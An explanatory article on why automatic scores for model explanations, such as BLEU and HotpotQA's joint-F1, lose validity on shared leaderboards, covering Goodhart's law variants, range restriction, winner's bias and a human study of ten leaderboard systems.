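# Why Automatic Scores for Model Explanations Lose Validity on Shared Leaderboards

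## How explanations are scored and ranked, and what makes a score valid

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Modern models compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters or more, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers therefore build systems that give an explanation along with the output. They mostly compare these systems by proxy scores, which a program computes in place of a direct measurement of explanation quality. Public leaderboards rank the systems by these scores. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic measures for explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The field has not agreed on a standard set.

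Ranking systems by proxy score assumes that a system with a higher score gives its users better explanations. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have seldom tested this assumption, and that even a score that has passed such a test can become invalid when a leaderboard ranks systems by it alone.

### Kinds of explanation and their scores

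Highlight explanations mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. If a classifier labels the review "I like this movie" as positive, the explanation might mark the word "like". Researchers usually score highlights by their overlap with the words that human annotators marked. Other scores need no annotators. Some measure how the model's prediction changes when a program deletes the marked words (comprehensiveness) or keeps only those words (sufficiency).

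Systems that answer questions from documents often return supporting facts, the sentences they select as evidence for the answer. For example, one question in the literature is about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. A good system answers 900,000 km² and returns two sentences, one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one that gives the Kalahari's size. The usual score is again overlap, here between the sentences the system returns and those that annotators chose.

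A free-text explanation is a newly written justification. Suppose a model reads that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and correctly concludes that a man is touching a truck. The human-written reference explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Researchers often score the model's explanation against such a reference with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. For each sequence length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of the model's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

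BLEU can score a wrong explanation far above a good one, as the truck example shows. If a model copies the reference but writes "painting" for "touching", the explanation becomes wrong, yet the four shares are 11/12, 9/11, 8/10 and 7/9, and BLEU comes to 0.83. "You cannot lean over a truck without making contact with it" is a good explanation, but plain BLEU gives it 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Automatic scores also correlated weakly with human ratings in two studies. Schuff and colleagues cite work by Kayser and colleagues on free-text explanations for questions about images, where the best of ten automatic scores reached an average rank correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings. In a study by Clinciu and colleagues, the best of eleven scores reached 0.39, while human ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other.

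Current language models add another form of free text, the chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Some recent scores for free text do not use a reference. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports how much better one model predicts another model's behaviour when it is given the other model's explanation. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

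### A HotpotQA question worked by hand

For the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write 112,779 questions, most of which a reader can answer only by combining two Wikipedia articles. The workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer, called supporting facts. In the "distractor" setting, a system receives ten paragraphs: the two the worker used and eight from an automatic search. In the harder "full wiki" setting, it must find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Each setting has its own 7,405 test questions.

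One question in the dataset asks for the former band of a member of the rock band Mother Love Bone who died just before the album "Apple" was released. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two relevant paragraphs contain eight numbered sentences in total, and the reference supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

Suppose a system answers "the band Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2 and 7. Precision is the share of the system's output that is in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that is in the output. F1 combines the two:

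F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first converts the answer to lower case and drops punctuation and articles, which leaves "band malfunkshun". One of these two words is in the reference answer. All three sentences the system selected are correct, but it missed two of the five correct sentences. To compute the joint score, the script multiplies the answer precision by the sentence precision, does the same for recall, and applies the F1 formula to the two products.

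| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Supporting facts | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Joint | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.55 |

The script computes joint-F1 for every question and averages the results over the test set. Scoring is stricter for yes/no questions, where any answer other than the exact word scores 0.

Sentences 1, 2 and 7 happen to be a good explanation. They name Malfunkshun, identify its singer as Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, and report that Wood died days before the release of "Apple". A reader can check the answer from these three sentences alone. Sentences 4, 6 and 7 describe Mother Love Bone and Wood's death but never mention Malfunkshun, so a reader can't check the answer from them. This set also has three correct sentences out of five, and its joint-F1 is again 0.55.

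Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, found the same fault in a real system's output. For the Ghanzi question, the system gave the correct area but selected an irrelevant sentence instead of the one that contains the area. Its answer-F1 was 1, its fact-F1 0.5 and its joint-F1 0.5, although a user could not have verified the answer. They also point to the opposite error. When a system answers wrongly but its selected sentences show where the mistake came from, the explanation is valuable because the user can catch the mistake. Joint-F1 still gives it 0 if the wrong answer shares no words with the right one.

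The reference itself is partly subjective. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers annotate each of 1,000 sampled questions, then scored the original worker's annotation against the new one that matched it best. The original workers reached a joint F1 of 82.55 out of 100, and matched both the answer and the full set of supporting sentences exactly in 52.3% of cases. They suggest that choosing supporting facts may be inherently more subjective than answering the question.

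### What a leaderboard does to a score

A shared leaderboard lets many teams compare systems under equal conditions. The organisers publish training questions but withhold the test set's reference answers so that nobody can train on them. In its distractor setting, HotpotQA requires teams to submit their code, which then runs on the hidden questions. The team receives its scores, and they are added to the leaderboard. Teams can still learn a little about the test set from each score, and they learn more with more attempts and faster feedback. Stanford NLP's *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* describes a course in which 162 student teams competed for four weeks on a hidden test set, with a leaderboard that updated immediately.

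The HotpotQA leaderboard shows exact-match and F1 scores for answers, for facts and for both jointly, but ranks systems by joint-F1. A system entered anonymously in July 2021 has an answer-F1 of 80.36, slightly better than the 80.24 of the system in 33rd place. Its fact-F1 is only 64.01, and it ranks 71st. A team that wants to rank near the top therefore has good reason to pick whichever of its candidate systems has the highest joint-F1, regardless of how else they differ. The leading systems have also drawn close together. The newest distractor entry, from August 2023, leads with a joint-F1 of 77.54, and the fifth-placed system has 76.02.

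Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Schuff and colleagues explain why this could happen on a leaderboard. Researchers may find that a score agrees with human ratings on an early set of systems. Later teams then build systems mainly to raise that score. The early systems no longer represent the ones on the leaderboard, so the original check does not show that the score is valid for the new ones.

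### Validity, faithfulness and plausibility

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, for a stated group of users and systems. The idea comes from psychological testing, which measures traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models. The paper separates the phenomenon a benchmark is about, the task used to represent it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim researchers draw from the result. On HotpotQA, researchers can compute the metric without error and still draw a wrong claim, if selecting the annotators' sentences is a poor substitute for explaining an answer. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers read 445 benchmark papers. Of these papers, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or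 statistical tests when comparing results.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, and asks researchers to state that inference and the conditions it needs. For example, a joint-F1 of 77.54 on an explanation benchmark supports the inference that a system's answers and sentences overlap heavily with the annotators' on the questions tested. Inferring that people using the system will notice more of its errors requires a further premise about those people, because the scoring script contains no information about them.

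"Explanation quality" also covers several properties, and an explanation can have one without another. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Schuff and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. System A gives an answer with an explanation that is both convincing and faithful. System B gives the same answer and the same explanation but reaches the answer by a different process, so its explanation is just as convincing but not faithful. In the HotpotQA example, A might connect Wood's two bands through sentences 1, 2 and 7, while B guesses Malfunkshun because it is the first band that the two paragraphs name. The scoring script compares a file of predictions with a file of references and has no access to the model. A and B therefore receive the same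 joint-F1, which shows that overlap scores of this kind cannot measure faithfulness.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's reasoning. People who could judge that match would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human-written reference explanations cannot measure faithfulness either, because they record how a person would justify the right answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the input or the model and observing what happens to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) stresses that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that there is no observable ground truth to settle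 which test is right.

People often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong, according to two 2026 studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). An odd-looking explanation is also hard to interpret. If a heat map over a photograph of a bird highlights the background, the model may be relying on the background, or the heat map may misrepresent a sound model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that you can't tell which by looking at the picture.

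### Quality for whom, and for what task

Sun lists utility, whether an explanation helps a person reach some goal, as a dimension separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Their invented system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model works.

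An explanation's usefulness can depend on who reads it. A heat map over a text can suit a developer looking for faults but be hard to understand for someone without a machine-learning background, and a flawless explanation in Spanish is useless to a reader who knows only English. People's own ratings are also an imperfect guide to how well an explanation helps them. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

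In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, Jessica Hullman argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a decision it is supposed to improve and describe how people are expected to use it. A doctor choosing a treatment, an applicant deciding whether to contest a refused loan and an engineer repairing a model need different information. Hullman, Guo and Ustun also propose a calculation to make before any user study. It measures how much better an ideal decision-maker, who sees all the details of each case and knows how they relate to outcomes, would decide than someone who knows only the general odds. If the difference is small, the details of a case hardly matter to the decision, and no explanation of them can help much. Researchers who find no benefit in a user study of such a task therefore learn little about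 the explanation.

A finding of validity therefore holds for the people and the task in the study that produced it. Schuff and colleagues argue that researchers can still measure quality objectively within a group of people who have similar backgrounds and goals, because such people respond to explanations in similar ways.

### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

A common way to check a proxy score is to collect human ratings for several systems and see whether the two measures put the systems in the same order. Kendall's tau expresses the agreement as a number from -1 to 1. Take four invented systems:

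| System | Proxy score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 3.9 |
| B | 75 | 4.3 |
| C | 71 | 3.1 |
| D | 64 | 3.6 |

Four systems form six pairs. In four of them (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), the system with the higher score also has the higher rating, so these pairs are concordant. In the other two (A and B, C and D), the system with the higher score has the lower rating, so these pairs are discordant. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs: (4 - 2) / 6 = 0.33. Variants of the formula handle ties.

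With so few systems, tau moves in big steps. If the raters had given A 4.4 instead of 3.9, tau would have doubled to 0.67. A random order of four systems reaches 0.67 or more one time in six. Tau also ignores distances. A and B are only two points apart on the proxy score, but reversing that pair lowers tau as much as reversing the pair A and D. When the systems in a comparison are close together, small errors in the ratings can reverse many pairs, and tau falls even though the score itself hasn't changed. Statisticians call this kind of fall in correlation range restriction.

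### Four processes that a ranking can hide

A leaderboard can change in several ways as it ages, and people easily confuse them. Suppose a board has 1,000 hidden questions on which annotators score about 83 against one another, which is the practical ceiling. The organisers hold back another 1,000 questions of the same kind, and a panel of readers rates explanations on both sets from 1 to 7. At the start, the best system scores 70 on either set, with a mean rating of 4.0. The top five systems' scores span eight points, and each extra point of score goes with an extra 0.1 in rating. The table shows four ways the following year might turn out.

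| Process | Best score, hidden set | Best score, fresh questions | Its rating, hidden set | Its rating, fresh questions | Span of leading five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 82 | 82 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Test-set overfitting | 76 | 70 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Metric overfitting | 76 | 76 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Validity drift | 70 | 70 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 |

Saturation means that the best systems score near the observed ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. The systems have made real progress, which carries over to new questions and which readers notice. Scores still predict ratings as they did before, but the predicted difference between the first and fifth systems is only 0.04 rating points, too little for a small panel to detect.

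Test-set overfitting means gains on one set of items that do not carry over to new items of the same kind. The winning team has found settings that suit these 1,000 questions by submitting repeatedly. Its explanations for those questions really are better, and readers rate them higher, but on new questions both the score and the readers' rating return to their original levels.

Metric overfitting raises a system's score even on fresh questions, but doesn't improve its explanations. Suppose the annotators tended to mark the opening sentence of every paragraph, whether or not it mattered. A system that picks up this habit would score higher on any set of questions they annotate, but its explanations would be no more helpful. If many such systems joined the leaderboard, the link between score and rating would weaken. But if the same share of entries had exploited the habit every year, the link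 would have been equally weak from the start, so there would be metric overfitting with no change over time.

Validity drift is a change over time in the relation between a score and human judgement, whatever its cause. It can happen without new submissions. For example, if professional fact-checkers replace a panel of casual readers, they may find the same explanations thin and rank the systems differently. The scores would stay the same but become a worse guide to what readers value.

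The tau between score and ratings can fall because of metric overfitting, a new panel of readers, or leading systems that have become nearly equal. Telling these causes apart requires scores on fresh questions, ratings for systems that differ widely in quality, and new ratings of old systems by the same kind of readers as before.

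## Theory: why choosing systems by a proxy can weaken its link with quality

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to pick the one that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the targeted measures. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, this led the economist Charles Goodhart to remark at a Sydney conference in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a humorous aside and had no deeper analysis behind it.

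The social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about public policy in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974; the journal version is Campbell (1979). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. The best-known wording of Goodhart's remark, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation in 1996 and Strathern with making it popular.

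### Four ways for a proxy to fail

These sayings describe an outcome but not how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect explanation scores.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for the error in it. HotpotQA's annotators often disagreed about which sentences to mark, so some systems will, by luck, match the annotators' arbitrary choices more often than others. These systems are more common at the top of a leaderboard than in the middle.

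Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores leads to a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose a score counts how many of the annotated sentences an explanation contains. Among explanations of one to three sentences, a higher count probably makes the answer easier to check. A system that returns entire articles gets a perfect score, but its readers have to search for the evidence themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this problem to extrapolation and notes that it is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

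Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so an automatic score can end up higher for longer answers. The same could happen with explanations, and a developer could then raise the score by padding them without telling the reader anything more.

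Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If a leaderboard ranks free-text explanations by BLEU, a team that mainly wants a high rank could train a second model to rewrite each explanation in the annotators' stock phrases. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that some people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward the British authorities paid for dead ones.

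A user who only picks the top system from a finished leaderboard can encounter regressional or extremal effects. Causal and adversarial effects require someone to change the systems, as teams on a live leaderboard do between submissions.

### The highest score overstates quality

The regressional case needs only a simple model. Write a system's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is its quality, expressed on the same scale as the score, and E is an error. The error is independent of quality and averages zero over all systems, so the score is not biased for or against anyone.

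If we keep only the systems that score above a threshold, then of two equally good systems, the one with the larger error is more likely to be kept. The kept systems therefore have positive errors on average, which means that on average their scores overstate their quality. A better system is also more likely to be kept than a worse one with the same error, so under these assumptions the kept systems are, on average, at least as good as all systems together.

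If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a system with score s is

mean + (s - mean) × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

Take a mean of 70, a quality variance of 16 and an error variance of 9. The fraction is 16/25 = 0.64. A system that scores 80 has an expected quality of 70 + 0.64 × 10 = 76.4, and the remaining 3.6 points are expected error. The overstatement grows with the number of systems in the comparison:

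| Number of systems | Expected top score | Expected quality of the top system | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 78.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 80.4 | 5.8 |

The winner of a larger contest is still a better system than the winner of a smaller one, so choosing by score still works, even though the winning score is a less accurate measure of quality.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the correction. In the example, anyone who knows the two variances can shrink each score towards the mean. This leaves the ranking unchanged if all systems have the same error variance, but can reverse the order if the error variances differ. A system that scores 79 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 78.5, which is higher than the 76.4 expected for the system that scored 80 with an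 error variance of 9.

The average overstatement also has an upper limit when the shape of the error distribution is unknown. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites a 1954 bound for independent errors that share one distribution. For ten systems with an error variance of 9, the limit is 6.2 points. A more general bound from 1985, which allows the errors to depend on one another in any way, gives 9 points. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that reducing all errors in proportion either helps or makes no difference when an organiser picks a fixed number of systems, even if the errors depend on quality. But when an organiser accepts every system that scores above a fixed bar, noisier scores can raise the average quality of those accepted. If the bar is low enough for nearly every system to pass, extra noise makes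 more of them fail, and the weaker ones fail more often. A high average among the accepted systems is therefore poor evidence that the score is accurate.

### When errors are occasionally enormous

When errors are normally distributed, choosing systems with better scores keeps improving quality. This depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions have light tails, while power-law distributions, such as that of city sizes, have heavy ones.

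Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assumed that error is independent of quality and raised the minimum S required for selection without limit. They proved that the average quality of the selected candidates also rises without limit if very large errors become rare fast enough and quality has no upper limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and very high quality is much rarer than very large error, the average returns to that of all candidates. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

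As the selected candidates' quality falls back toward the average, the relationship between score and quality among them can turn negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show why this happens when errors follow a power law and quality lies between 0 and 1. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the selection threshold, and under a power law, candidates that need larger errors also tend to exceed the threshold by more. Above a high enough threshold, poorer candidates therefore score higher on average. The paper's calculations suggest that if score and quality correlate at 0.9 over all candidates, keeping fewer than about half of them may already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%.

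Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give results for picking the single highest scorer from a growing number of candidates, when quality has an upper limit:

| Error | Expected quality of the top scorer as candidates are added |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible quality |
| Laplace, whose tails thin out at an exponential rate | Rises, then levels off below the best possible |
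| Student's t, with heavy tails | Rises at first, then returns to the average of all candidates |
| Normal, but with the widest spread at one level of quality | Approaches that level, which can be below the average |

In the last row, error depends on quality, which can make choosing by score worse than choosing at random. For example, good explanations might all get middling BLEU scores because writers can phrase them in many ways. Most bad ones might score near zero, while a few copy the reference almost word for word but get one decisive word wrong. The highest scorer among a thousand explanations would then likely be one of these bad copies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet quality falls without limit as the score required for selection rises. A heavier error tail at lower quality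 is enough to cause this.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the pattern in this line of work as follows: choosing systems by score is useful when quality has a heavier tail than error, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as error's tail grows heavier relative to quality's.

A high overall correlation between a proxy and quality does little to ensure that the proxy's top choice is good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure correlated at about 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal, but the measure's top-ranked setting scored only 986.

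Evidence from real proxies is milder. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. They found that the models' scores mostly looked consistent with light tails, though they add that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the answers overall. In one of these, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 5.9 percentage points less often than picking the higher-scoring of two.

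Very large errors are less likely in leaderboard scores. Joint-F1 cannot exceed 1 on any question, and HotpotQA averages it over thousands of questions, so luck on individual questions mostly cancels out. Averaging does not remove errors that affect many questions in the same direction, and teams can introduce such errors by how they build their systems.

### When teams work on the score alone

A second model adds the teams' choices. Let a be the part of a system's score that comes from better explanations, and b the part that comes from work that raises only the score, such as copying the annotators' phrasing. Then

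S = a + b and Q = a

If a and b are uncorrelated, the covariance of score and quality is var(a), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = √( var(a) / (var(a) + var(b)) )

Suppose that early systems differ mainly in how well they find evidence, with var(a) = 9 and var(b) = 1. The correlation between score and quality is √0.9, or 0.95. A few years later, most systems find evidence about equally well but differ in how much their teams have tuned them to the score. With var(a) = 1 and var(b) = 4, the correlation is √0.2, or 0.45.

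Two changes contribute to this fall. If only the tuning had become more varied, with variances of 9 for quality and 4 for tuning, the correlation would be 0.83. If the systems had only become more alike in quality, with both variances at 1, it would be 0.71.

The formula depends on the spread of b but not on its average. If every team adds six points by copying phrases, var(b) is zero and the correlation is 1. The leaderboard still ranks the systems correctly, but it shows six points of progress that readers will never notice. A correlation can therefore fail to reveal metric overfitting, as well as falsely indicate it.

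The correlation can also become negative if work on the score takes time away from work on quality. Suppose every team has ten hours. An hour of real improvement adds one point to both quality and score, and an hour of tuning adds two points to the score alone. A team that spends h hours on real improvement has Q = h and S = h + 2(10 - h) = 20 - h. The correlation across teams is -1, even without a heavy tail, and a team that spends no time on real improvement gets the highest score. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive a general formula for correlated, normally distributed quality and error. It implies this reversal when error varies more than quality and the two have a strong enough negative correlation. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post on the results for independent errors, explains that earlier work had already covered cases where pursuing one goal uses up what another needs. The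 post was meant to show that bad outcomes are possible without such competition.

### A correlation can fall because systems become alike

Range restriction lowers a correlation even when nobody has tried to raise the score. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A note on correcting for restriction of ranges which underestimate Pearson correlations* gives the extreme example of a group of people who all have an IQ of 100, in which IQ cannot correlate with memory or anything else.

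Less extreme cases follow a formula. Suppose score and quality correlate at r over a varied set of systems, and set the variance of quality to 1. The score then accounts for r² of that variance, and the remaining 1 - r² is scatter around the line that predicts quality from the score. Now look at a subset of systems whose scores have u times the original standard deviation. The part that the score accounts for shrinks to r²u², while the scatter stays at 1 - r². The new correlation is

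r' = ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.24, the denominator is √0.4176 ≈ 0.646, and r' is about 0.37. The correlation falls even though nobody has gamed the metric and a given score still predicts the same quality.

The model with quality variance 16 and error variance 9 also has a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality. If a leaderboard displays only the top-scoring tenth of those systems, the standard deviation of the displayed scores is 0.41 times the original, so the correlation drops to 0.48. The average quality is 75.6 for the displayed systems, compared with 70 for all systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart: as the cutoff rises, the correlation among the systems above it approaches zero, but their average quality keeps rising.

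### Observations that separate the two explanations

A drop from 0.8 to 0.37, on HotpotQA or another leaderboard, could thus come from metric overfitting, from systems becoming more alike, or from both. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these causes.

The easiest check uses the spread of the scores. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the formula in reverse, which statisticians call Thorndike's Case 2. Suppose the new systems' scores have 0.3 times the old spread. If researchers measure a correlation of 0.37 among these systems, the correction returns the original 0.80, so the narrower range accounts for the whole fall. If they measure 0.20, it returns only 0.56, so something else must have contributed.

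In the example of score-only work, the standard deviation of the scores fell from √10 to √5. The formula predicts that this would lower the correlation from 0.95 to 0.90, but the correlation fell to 0.45. The extra drop does not prove that teams tuned more, because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter and selection on the score alone. When systems become more alike in quality, so that the variance of quality falls from 9 to 1 while the variance of the rest of the score stays at 1, the formula predicts 0.80 but the true correlation is 0.71.

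Rating old and new systems together gives stronger evidence. Researchers would run both groups on fresh questions, have the same kind of readers rate all the explanations, and fit a line that predicts ratings from scores among the old systems. If the new systems differ only because someone selected them by score, their average falls on this line. If they have really improved, it falls on or above the line, because the line's predictions discount part of every high score as luck. In the example with a mean of 70, old systems that score 80 have an average quality of 76.4, while new systems that average 80 through real improvement have an average quality of 80. If the new systems' average quality falls clearly below 76.4, their scores contain points that readers do not value. The test can miss smaller numbers of these points, since new systems with three of them would have an average quality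 of 77, which is still above the line.

Researchers can also test a suspected trick directly by adding it to one system, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score rises while the ratings stay the same. If so, the trick can raise the score without improving the ratings, but the test doesn't show how many teams on the leaderboard use it.

Comparing correlations also requires enough systems. If ten systems give a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95, so a difference between correlations of 0.8 and 0.37 in two groups of ten could be chance.

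## A human study of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (released in 2022, revised in 2023), Schuff and colleagues tested HotpotQA's scores by showing people the output of systems on its leaderboard. They chose ten systems from 24 submissions whose teams let them use the predictions for the hidden test questions. Nine ranked from 3rd to 65th, and the tenth, DecompRC, had no rank because it reports only answer scores.

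They also built five synthetic systems as extreme cases. One returned the reference answers and reference sentences. Three others replaced the answers, the sentences or both with random ones. The fifth gave the reference answers along with every sentence in the ten paragraphs, about 41 on average.

Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned five to each system. Each worker saw their assigned system's output for 25 questions from a pool of 100. After each question, workers judged whether the answer was correct. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanation helped them decide whether the answer was correct (utility) and how much it helped them understand how the system reached its answer (consistency). The researchers recorded the time spent on each question. At the end, workers rated their mental effort and completed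 a four-item questionnaire used to score the system's usability from 0 to 100.

The table gives the averages. It also includes LocA, a score explained below.

| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | Usability | Utility | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 76.5 | 0.98 | 97.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| AMGN | 74.2 | 0.95 | 86.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Longformer | 73.2 | 0.72 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| S2G-large | 72.3 | 0.12 | 88.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
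| HGN | 71.0 | 0.97 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Text-CAN | 66.0 | 0.92 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| SAE | 62.9 | 0.86 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| IRC | 59.2 | 0.77 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| GRN | 58.5 | 0.89 | 68.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| DecompRC | – | – | 78.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Reference answers, reference sentences | 100.0 | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Reference answers, all sentences | 11.8 | 1.00 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Reference answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 0.03 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
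| Random answers, reference sentences | 1.9 | 0.12 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Random answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 0.11 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Workers clearly noticed gross faults. When correct answers came with random sentences, utility fell from 6.2 to 2.4. Random answers with the reference sentences got a utility of 5.4, almost as high as the 5.6 of AMGN, which has the second-best joint-F1 of the real systems. Good evidence lets a reader reject a wrong answer, but this combination scores only 1.9 out of 100 on joint-F1.

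### Correlations between scores and ratings

With all submission dates pooled, Schuff and colleagues found that most Kendall correlations between proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Joint-F1 correlated moderately with consistency. They also report that joint-F1's correlations with the ratings fell over three years of submissions.

The paper labels the full set of correlations "per HIT", Mechanical Turk's term for a single task, so each worker probably counted as a separate data point. One worker's ratings are noisy, which lowers such correlations. The system averages in the table are less noisy. Calculated from those averages across the nine ranked systems, joint-F1 has a tau of 0.56 with usability, 0.25 with consistency and -0.17 with utility, if ties count as neither concordant nor discordant. A random order of nine systems gives a tau at least 0.56 away from zero about one time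 in twenty, so the usability result is borderline and the other two could easily be chance.

Joint-F1 may therefore partly indicate which systems people find usable. The averages show no sign that it identifies explanations that help people check an answer, but they are a poor test of this because seven of the nine systems have a utility between 6.1 and 6.3. Such a narrow range may hide a real relationship.

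Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that account for the correlations among many measures. A measure's loading is its correlation with a factor. They applied 14 methods for choosing the number of factors, and the most common result was four factors, which four of the methods gave.

| What the factor mostly reflects | Measures, with their loadings |
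|---|---|
| Answers | Four answer scores (0.97 to 0.98), rated correctness (0.80) |
| Selected sentences | Four sentence scores (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint-F1 (0.55) |
| Perceived explanation quality | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), joint recall (0.64), utility (0.63), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53), completion time (0.24) |
| Length | Number of words and number of sentences (0.95 each) |

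The answer scores share a factor with people's judgements of correctness, so they seem to measure correctness as intended, but joint-F1 shares no factor with any human rating. Schuff and colleagues conclude that no explanation score corresponds to a particular human rating, and that joint recall, joint precision and LocA may capture perceived quality better than joint-F1.

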